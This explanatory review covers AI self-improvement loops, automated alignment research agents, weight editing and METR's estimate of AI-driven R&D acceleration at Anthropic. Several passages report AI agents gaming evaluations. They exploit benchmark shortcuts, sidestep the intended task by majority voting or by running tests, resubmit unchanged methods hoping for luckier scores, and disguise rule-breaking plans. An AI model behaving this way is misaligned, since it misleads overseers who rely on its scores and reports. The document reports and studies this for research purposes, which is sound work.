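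The starting agents again scored 0.0 because of the format problem, so part of the 0.63 comes from fixing it. More importantly, the advantage faded with time. When the researchers let the improver keep changing and ran the system for 200 rounds on grading, it reached 0.640 starting from a carried-over hyperagent and 0.610 starting from the first version, and the difference was not significant. The earlier practice saved time, but there's no clear evidence that it raised the score the system could eventually reach.

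The researchers also gave a carried-over improver an existing human-designed grader, which scored 0.670 on the test problems. After 200 rounds, the best version scored 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes the practice problems, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The original grader tended to call partly correct solutions either right or wrong. The new one gave more intermediate grades but recognised fully correct solutions less often. A gain of 4 points on a good starting system is probably a better guide to what such a loop would add in practice than a rise from zero.

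### The parts that stayed fixed

A hyperagent can rewrite its prompts, tools, memory and control logic, but not the language model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. In a separate experiment, the researchers also let it rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run it soon reinvented versions of the classic method UCB, which favours options that have scored well but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The average score over the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the system's own rules and 0.532 with the rule designed by people. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the experiment gave no evidence that the system can design a better search than its makers.

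Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, which they think may be due to the fixed tasks and scoring. They also measured progress by round rather than by the computing used, and later versions could make more model calls in each round, so part of the gain could come from extra computing.

Researchers could test for acceleration by saving the improver at several points in a run and giving each copy the same starting agent and budget. If improvement were accelerating, each copy would improve the agent more than the previous copy did, and by a growing margin.

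### Choosing which part to change

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran something close to that test in *RSIFlow* (October 2026). Their improver, GPT-5.6 Sol, works on a much smaller task agent built on Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. In each round, it reads records of the agent's attempts and chooses whether to retrain the small model on its own successful attempts, edit the agent's harness, or have the agent revise its outputs. The loop accepts the first change that raises the score on a batch of practice tasks. The improver, whose weights never change, then writes down what worked and under which conditions, and adds these notes to its own harness.

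The agent practised on 3,000 tasks in programming, tool use and answering questions by search. The researchers tested it on 744 other tasks, most from benchmarks it hadn't practised on. With Qwen3-4B, the improver chose to edit the harness twice, retrain the model twice and then revise outputs. The average score rose from 32.2% after the first round to 51.2% after the fifth. The best competing method reached 45.2%. Hyperagents reached 41.3%, but it couldn't retrain the model, so that comparison isn't quite even. Some of the last round's gain may come from extra computing, since the agent could then revise and resubmit its programs.

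When the improver could choose what to change in each round, its average was about 4 points higher than under the best fixed policy. Always editing the harness averaged 47.1%, always revising outputs averaged 45.2%, and always retraining averaged 42.4%. *RSIFlow* is one of the few self-improvement studies that measure the value of choosing a method.

The researchers also had five successive versions of the improver each work on the same untrained agent. Averaged over the three kinds of task, the agent scored 37.5% on its own and 41.1%, 40.8%, 47.8%, 49.8% and 51.3% after the five versions had worked on it. The improver clearly got better at this job. But after the 7-point jump at the third version, the gains slowed to 2.0 and 1.5 points, and chance could move an average over this many tasks by about 2 points. The improver may also have been collecting advice about these particular kinds of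 task. *RSIFlow* has no test like the grading one, in which the improver had to work on something new.

The improver's model also made a large difference. On one programming benchmark, the system gained 24.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol as the improver, 11.6 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 4.9 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A strong improver can pass on knowledge that a small agent lacks, which is closer to teaching than to self-improvement.

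### One model in every role

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, August 2026) avoids this problem by using a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in three roles. The model plays text-based games through a harness, rewrites that harness, and rewrites the strategy for rewriting, including how to pick a starting version and which candidates to keep. The code that runs the third role is frozen. Each type of game gets its own harness, and each run lasts five rounds. The model reasons at length when it rewrites but not when it plays, so longer reasoning during play can't explain the gains.

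Both Zhou and the *RSIFlow* researchers ran versions with the improver frozen, which makes it possible to separate the two sources of gain:

| Test | Start | Frozen improver | Editable improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RSIFlow*, 744 separate tasks | 37.5 | 45.5 | 51.2 |
| Zhou, five games, same tasks with new random starts | 18.9 | 33.1 | 41.4 |
| Zhou, BreakStop puzzles, unseen | 3.3 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
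| Zhou, GoTo puzzles, unseen | 18.2 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Zhou, Make puzzles, unseen | 0.0 | 33.8 | 36.3 |

In the first two rows, a frozen improver accounts for about 60% of the total gain, and letting it change accounts for the rest. In the last three rows, the harness still works on unseen puzzles, but an editable improver adds almost nothing. On BreakStop and GoTo, there was hardly any room for improvement. On Make there was plenty, but scores varied so much between puzzles that the 2.5-point difference could be chance. Zhou's evidence for an editable improver therefore comes mainly from games the system had practised on.

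Over five rounds of one run on Make, the system added a plan tracker, a map of the puzzle and a routine that finds the shortest path. By the end, the language model picked the targets and ordinary code did the navigation. In Crafter, a survival game, the most useful changes made hidden information visible, such as the reward so far and the items the player was carrying. The score rose through the fourth round and fell in the fifth, so the system exported the fourth version.

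The loop made little progress on the hardest game, a version of NetHack, where the agent scored 0.0 at the start and 0.2 at the end. When every variant scores zero, the improver can't use the scores to determine which change was better. Zhou also concludes that a better harness can't make up for abilities the model lacks.

### Which gains survive on unseen tasks?

Meta-Harness, introduced in March 2026, is a well-known loop with a fixed improver. A strong coding agent reads the code, scores and records of every earlier harness, then writes new ones. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined what the gains from Meta-Harness and two other loops consist of. Of those two, SkillOpt edits only skills, while AHE edits prompts, tools, skills and memory. The study tested 25 combinations of loop, benchmark and model, with Opus 4.8 as the improver.

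One method compares four scores. Suppose the original harness scores 40% and the evolved one 80%. The original scores 50% when given as much computing as the evolved one, for instance to make several attempts and take a vote. The evolved harness scores 55% when researchers disable the shortcuts that fit only this benchmark. Of the 40-point gain, 10 points come from extra computing and 25 from overfitting, so at most 5 points could be a general improvement.

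In the 21 combinations with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%, so at most about a third came from general improvement. The clearest shortcut was in LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions about research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 practice questions, one option was a statement that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and this option was always right. All three loops found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that searched for the statement, SkillOpt turned the pattern into a default rule, and AHE instructed the agent to choose that option without solving the problem.

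Testing on unseen questions doesn't always reveal such shortcuts. Some of LiveMath's test questions contain the same option, and with the smallest model, the evolved harness got all 53 of those right but only 22 of the 71 without it. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the harness for that model grew from 66 to 503 lines and scored 100% on the practice tasks without calling the language model. It contained a list of places where each object was likely to be. Scores on new household tasks were almost as high, even for types of task left out of practice. Ding and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.8 already knew the benchmark and wrote its knowledge into the code.

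Outside ALFWorld, gains were smaller on unseen tasks than on practice tasks in 13 of 15 combinations, and less than half as large in 8. In 4, the evolved harness did worse than the original. Two of these were on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software. Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts or extra computing there, so the method counted the whole practice gain as possibly general. But the practice gains were only 8.3 and 12.5 points, and the noise calculation suggests one way gains of that size can vanish on new tasks.

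A common safeguard is to choose the final harness by its score on a separate validation set. With Meta-Harness, this improved the result on unseen tasks in 10 of 16 combinations and worsened it in 6. Wang and colleagues used the same safeguard when they ran AHE on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks and tested the result on 34 others. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The average was 63.2% before and after.

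Loops of this kind work better when the harness only has to suit one task. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which the player must discover the rules and the goal. They gave two versions of an agent 2,000 actions each. One could only revise its play, while the other could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools during the game. Rewriting the harness raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Memory alone accounted for about half of the gain with Opus and less than a third with GPT. The tools the agents wrote included one that compares successive screens.

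Wang and colleagues think the games suit this method because they are unfamiliar, leave a lot of room to improve and give constant feedback, whereas a simple harness is already enough for most solvable Terminal-Bench tasks. The gains were smaller on five long simulation games, where the agents started with harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for them. Over 12 hours of play, rewriting the harness raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

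## How do AI agents choose their approach when they run research themselves?

AI agents can choose research methods well when people give them a score to improve and an easy way to test ideas. In two 2026 studies, agents found better training methods than human researchers had, and they changed their approach as results came in. But people set the goal and most of the rules in every case, and the agents' discoveries didn't clearly make them better at the next round of research.

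An agent doing research makes the same four decisions as an agent writing a proof, because a training recipe is also a technique. Mistakes waste more time and compute in research, since testing one idea can mean training a model.

### Nine agents on one problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on the AI safety problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model stands in for the people and teaches a stronger one by showing it answers, some of them wrong. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform its teacher.

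The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% right if it trained on correct answers. If it reaches 75% after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four of the most promising published methods and reached 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. Model calls and training cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' time.

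Anthropic chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents chose the methods, ran the experiments and analysed the results. Each agent had its own workspace, and a server returned a score for any idea it submitted. The agents shared code and posted findings on a forum, so one agent's result could shape another's next attempt. The model doing the research stayed the same throughout.

### How much direction to give

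In the main run, Anthropic gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to change how much weight each training example gets. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

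Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to favour the same ideas, and nine agents testing one idea learn little more than one agent would.

Too much direction did more harm. Agents made much less progress when Anthropic required them to propose ideas, then make a plan, then write the code. Without this fixed workflow, they designed small experiments to test an idea before committing to larger ones.

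Running a short trial before each full experiment can save time. Suppose, for example, that one idea in ten works and a full experiment takes ten hours, so testing ten ideas takes 100 hours. If a one-hour trial keeps every good idea and rejects 80% of the bad ones, trials of all ten ideas take 10 hours. Full experiments on the one good idea and an average of 1.8 bad ones take another 28, for a total of 38 hours. An agent that must finish its plan before it writes any code can't easily work this way.

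The Meta-Reasoning Agent also followed fixed stages, and it did better than a freer controller when the budget was large. But its stages only governed how it made each decision, and it could assign any kind of work. Anthropic's workflow fixed the order of the work, which may be why it hurt performance.

### Whether the discoveries held up elsewhere

The agents found their methods on a set of chat tasks, and Anthropic then applied the best two to mathematics and coding. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse.

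Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only that one idea, with a simple scoring method, so the result is weak evidence that such discoveries can't carry over to production. Anthropic does say the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given, and suggests letting them test on several kinds of task while they search.

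Some agents also found ways around the problem. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task, where the strong model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against tests and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

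Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", a sense of which ideas will work. This is plausible for this problem, which the company picked because it has one objective score. It is less plausible where each test takes weeks or where nobody can score the result.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Each behaviour had three to five public benchmarks. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one.

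| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | 57% |
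| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |

The score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 60%. Agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general ability.

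Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, starting from a shared survey of published methods. For every attempt, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a short paper on the top one. It had to finish the paper before seeing any result, so it couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. A second model checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules, and the agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The April results suggest fixing less of the procedure than this, but a fixed procedure probably does less harm when a full test takes only half an hour.

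### Did human ideas help the agents?

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. For deception, Anthropic reports that six human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' best methods closed 85%, but this compares the average of first attempts with the best of many. When Anthropic compares the best method from each side, the agents' method did 20% better.

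Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. A 48-hour run with five agents would therefore cost about $960, plus the computing for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. So the study supports using agents to try many ideas on a problem where results can be scored well, but it doesn't show how agents compare with researchers who can also run experiments.

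Chen and colleagues then tested whether a person should choose the starting direction. They launched 30 runs that each began with one human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own. Agents in the first group had to try the human idea faithfully first, but could drop it if something else clearly worked better. Both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

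In April, by contrast, different starting points had helped a lot. The August agents already shared a survey of known methods, which may have given them enough to choose from. They also worked on well-studied problems, where the obvious first idea is often good. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

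The agents did change method when another scored better, moving from imitating good answers to preference optimisation on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty. Chen and colleagues also ran two agents that could use only methods a model judged novel. These agents scored as well as or better than the ordinary runs, but in separate simulated conversations the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Forcing an agent away from its favourite technique can therefore lead to a better one, though not reliably.

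Shared knowledge seemed to matter more than internet access. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the agents' forum lowered the share of the gap closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. The starting figures, 23.3% and 29.4%, differ by about as much as the forum seemed to add, so these effects may be partly due to chance. Removing internet access made no detectable difference.

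### Results on new tests and a stronger model

The August methods generalised better than the April methods. The top method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In the simulated conversations, the trained models behaved better than the originals on almost every failure. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark instead of several, the result didn't generalise, which supports Anthropic's advice to test on several kinds of task.

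Within a run, agents could build on earlier attempts because they kept notes and could extend one another's code. But the gains were in the small models, which did none of the research.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not invent training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

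This is a better result on a production model than the one in April, but Sonnet 5 was directly optimising the simulated conversations that produced the 65%. Chen and colleagues also measured only ten failures and didn't check whether the gains would persist after further reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which they excluded. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

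### A loop that stopped trusting its own score

An AI agent has to choose its experiments more carefully when each one is expensive. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that improved a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family over several weeks. The model competed in a public logic-puzzle contest, where the researchers could compare it with human submissions.

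Each of the four rounds had eight identical agents. One reran the standard recipe to measure how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as to the mix of training data or the training schedule. An improver then read their results and rewrote the search policy, which contained instructions for the next eight on what to explore, which settings to start from and which ideas to avoid.

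The designers had first tried separate agents for data, training and evaluation that passed work to one another. This didn't work, though Shi and colleagues give no figures. They think reasoning across the whole problem is the skill current agents lack most, and that specialised roles break it up. Each handover also passed on unnoticed changes along with the intended ones, so the system couldn't tell which change had helped. As with Anthropic's workflow, copying how a human team divides its work seems to have been a mistake.

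The loop used an internal test score to guide its search and the contest's public leaderboard as an outside check:

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries. In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply by training on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's weakest area, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. They also gave those puzzles less weight, which lowered the internal score on them without hurting the leaderboard score. The improver concluded that the internal score had become misleading, and for round 4 it asked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.

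Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about how to search, not just a better recipe. It is a good example of a system changing its approach based on evidence. But people had already given the improver permanent rules to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to monitor the gap between the scores. The improver worked out which puzzles caused the gap and what to do about it.

Amazon's researchers set the goal, wrote the starting code and fixed the rules, while the agents and the improver chose the changes. Gains carried over between rounds only through the written policy, since every round restarted from the same model and code to keep results comparable. The improver gained only its notes. The leaderboard score rose by 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, with no sign of acceleration. The system read the leaderboard after each round, so the 0.86 score doesn't come from an untouched test.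 Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once.

### Editing a model's weights directly

Agents can also edit a model's weights directly instead of training it. Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced this method as weight-space programming in November 2026. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises their main experiment, in which they asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics. Astra could inspect the weights and run the model on 50 batches of practice problems, but it couldn't train it.

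Astra found that the small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. It traced the fault to one direction, a pattern in the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and subtracted that pattern from two of the model's 24 layers, which changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%.

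The edit was so small that it probably freed an ability the model already had but couldn't use because it kept looping, rather than teaching it mathematics. Other ways of stopping the loops also work. When Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, it edited the model's output stage to make the choice of words more random and to change how likely the model was to write "Wait" or end its reasoning. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) used ordinary training on the model's own answers, changed only 140 weights and reached 39.0%.

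In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra search three times for an edit to the same model. The table compares these searches with the others on MATH-500. Each group took its own measurement of the original model, so the starting scores differ.

| Editor | Edit | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, at MIT | 131,072 weights in two layers | 7.9% to 48.1% |
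| Claude Opus 5.5, in Kundu's replication | The output stage | 6.7% to 58.1% |
| Astra, first search by Hu and colleagues | 1,023 weights in one layer | 8.35% to 37.80% |
| Astra, second search | 1,037,572 weights in the same layer | +5.00 points |
| Astra, third search | 1,981,083 weights in the same layer | +27.30 points |

The edits that worked had little in common except that they reduced looping. The second search changed a thousand times as many weights as the first but gained about a sixth as much, so even a strong agent can choose a poor edit. The method had little effect on models with few loops to remove. Claude's edits to another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, lowered its score by 0.8 points. Astra's best candidate for the larger Qwen3.5-9B, which already scored 97.7%, lowered its score by 0.35 points.

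Astra was fairly careful about when to give up on an edit. Hu and colleagues found that it kept the original weights in 6 of 16 searches across seven benchmarks because it couldn't confirm that its edit helped. One of the rejected edits, for the 9B model, had gained 29.69 points on practice problems, so an agent that trusted practice scores would have submitted it.

In all these experiments, people set the goal, the budget and the limits on what an agent could change, and the agent chose the edits. The agent was improving a different model, so no gain could make it better at editing in the next round.

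### Models that edit themselves

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-weight Qwen model access to its own weights and let it run itself up to 20 times. In one session, the model compared its internal states on answers that finished with those on answers that ran out of tokens. It first edited a late layer, where the difference was largest, but found in testing that this hurt. It then moved to an early layer, where a small edit helped. The 4-billion and 9-billion versions mostly added random noise to their weights, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero.

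In eight later sessions, the model used a separate test on reserved problems to help decide whether to submit its edit. It withdrew in five and submitted in three. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The gain came mainly from fewer answers running out of tokens, so the edit again seems to have let the model use an ability it already had. On one problem, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times without answering.

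Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose over the eight sessions and never fell, but this is not evidence of bootstrapping. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one instead of adding to it. Three unrelated edits would come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

The model also partly repaired a copy of itself in which Fan and colleagues had overwritten some weights with noise. It found the damaged part and raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. But it also changed 19 parts that weren't damaged. Without those changes, the copy would have scored 55.0%.

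In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B repeatedly edited its own weights. A fixed program kept the edits that did better on practice questions, and the edited model then proposed the next edit, so gains could accumulate. The best runs raised its score from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. Six ordinary runs on each benchmark, which the researchers had picked in advance, gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

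The model showed little sign of choosing its edits sensibly. When the system listed the weights by layer, 62% of the edits went to the first layer on the list, but when the list was in random order, that layer got 2.9%. The model often copied numbers it had just read, and it explained one edit with a sentence about the price of a chair. The loop worked because the fixed program discarded most of the model's proposals.

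Ling and colleagues also compared the loop with two simpler ones. Keeping the editor's original weights and changing only the problem-solving copy worked about as well on average. Random edits matched the model on GSM8K, with best scores of 32.8% and 31.9%. On MATH-500, random edits found no improvement with the same budget, while the model's edits reached 17.3%. So the model's edits were sometimes better than random ones, but changing its weights didn't make it better at editing.

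## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026, outside assessors estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI help explained most of the increase. People still choose most research directions, and the data can't yet show whether the gains build on themselves.

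Most research agents in published experiments have improved a different, smaller model. Inside an AI company, models help build their successors, so a gain in one model could speed up work on the next.

### What METR measured

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its staff spent August 12 to October 29 at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and internal surveys. METR took no payment, but it got free use of Anthropic's models.

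METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 would mean, for example, that scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
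|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main calculation | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The speed-up may be small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

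METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The index mostly covers well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check. Training with outcome rewards also needs checkable answers, so it probably improves models most on this kind of task, and progress on vaguer work could be slower. But METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

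Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier figure of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR included unreleased models.

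Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the figure just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. This is only weak confirmation, because both estimates rely on the company's data.

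### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train models, doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes contributed substantially in late 2025.

That 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all progress. With a ratio of 1.9, the increase is 0.9, of which AI contributes 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the lower ratio of 1.4 and the same 80%, AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

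Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. In informal polls in October, users of the most capable internal model estimated about 12 times. METR regards the October answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a gain in one person's output does not mean an equal gain for the company.

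Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains why even the lower figure could be a strong claim. On one reading, it means AI is as useful as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considers that very unlikely.

The polls and METR's estimate can both be roughly right if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose AI makes 55% of a company's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take 100 days now takes about 50 (45 + 4.6), so the company is only twice as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 45 days would remain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems and people now struggle to review it all.

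AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous work contributes less, although METR saw signs that this could change soon. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Who chooses the next experiment?

Claude is already very good at improving a result when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how slow the starting code is, but the comparison between models is fair because they all get the same task.

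Deciding what to try next is a harder test, and Anthropic compared its models with its researchers on it. The comparison used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It had four steps:

1. Anthropic found 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour, meaning a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered.
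2. It showed a model the work up to that moment and asked for the next step.
3. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's proposal with what the researcher had done.
4. Anthropic counted how often this judge preferred the model's proposal.

The judge preferred the proposals of Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in 51% of cases and those of Mythos Preview in 64%. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

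These figures don't show that Claude has better research judgment than people, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

If a quarter of a researcher's decisions were like those in the 129 cases and the rest were like those in the other 127, the judge would prefer Claude's proposal in about 31% of all decisions (a quarter of 64% plus three-quarters of 20%). The judge would prefer Claude's proposals more often than not only if more than about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were weak. A researcher could still gain by taking Claude's advice at the right moments, but would have to recognise those moments without hindsight. A model router has the same problem when it must choose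 between two models before either has answered.

The judge is another weakness. It might favour proposals that resemble its own, although it often preferred the researchers' strong moves, which suggests that any such bias is limited. It could also see the outcome of the researcher's choice but not of Claude's, so Claude's untried proposal could look better because its problems had no chance to appear.

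All these decisions came after a person had chosen what to investigate. Anthropic says that Claude no longer needs people to supply the method in engineering work, but still has large gaps in choosing goals. The company still sees people as better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach won't work. When agents beat Anthropic's researchers on the problem of supervising stronger models, people had also chosen the problem and how to score the results.

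### Human and agent contributions to a training record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public record of how people and agents contribute to the same research. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. In an April post, METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

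A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, graded each idea as shallow, moderate, deep or a breakthrough. Upgrading a software library counted as shallow. The one example of a breakthrough was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights, which developers of much larger models later adopted.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The agents' contributions included faster access to memory and a better schedule for training on short sequences. One agent, Station, also found that a software setting had had no effect for months. All four ideas adapted or imported existing techniques, and none was deep or a breakthrough.

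Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. About a third of the records set after the first 20 were new inventions. If agents invented at the same rate as the human contestants, four records would still contain no invention about one time in five. METR also doesn't know how much people directed the agents, how much computing they used or how many attempts failed.

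Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast, and deep ideas and breakthroughs added a further factor of about 1.5. An agent that only worked through shallow and moderate ideas could therefore have produced much of the progress, though it wouldn't have invented Muon.

In later tests, agents worked on similar problems without a human partner. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the six models METR tested on the speedrun made only small contributions. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, and the contestants it interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. An agent that can test ideas with little effort has an advantage in that kind of search.

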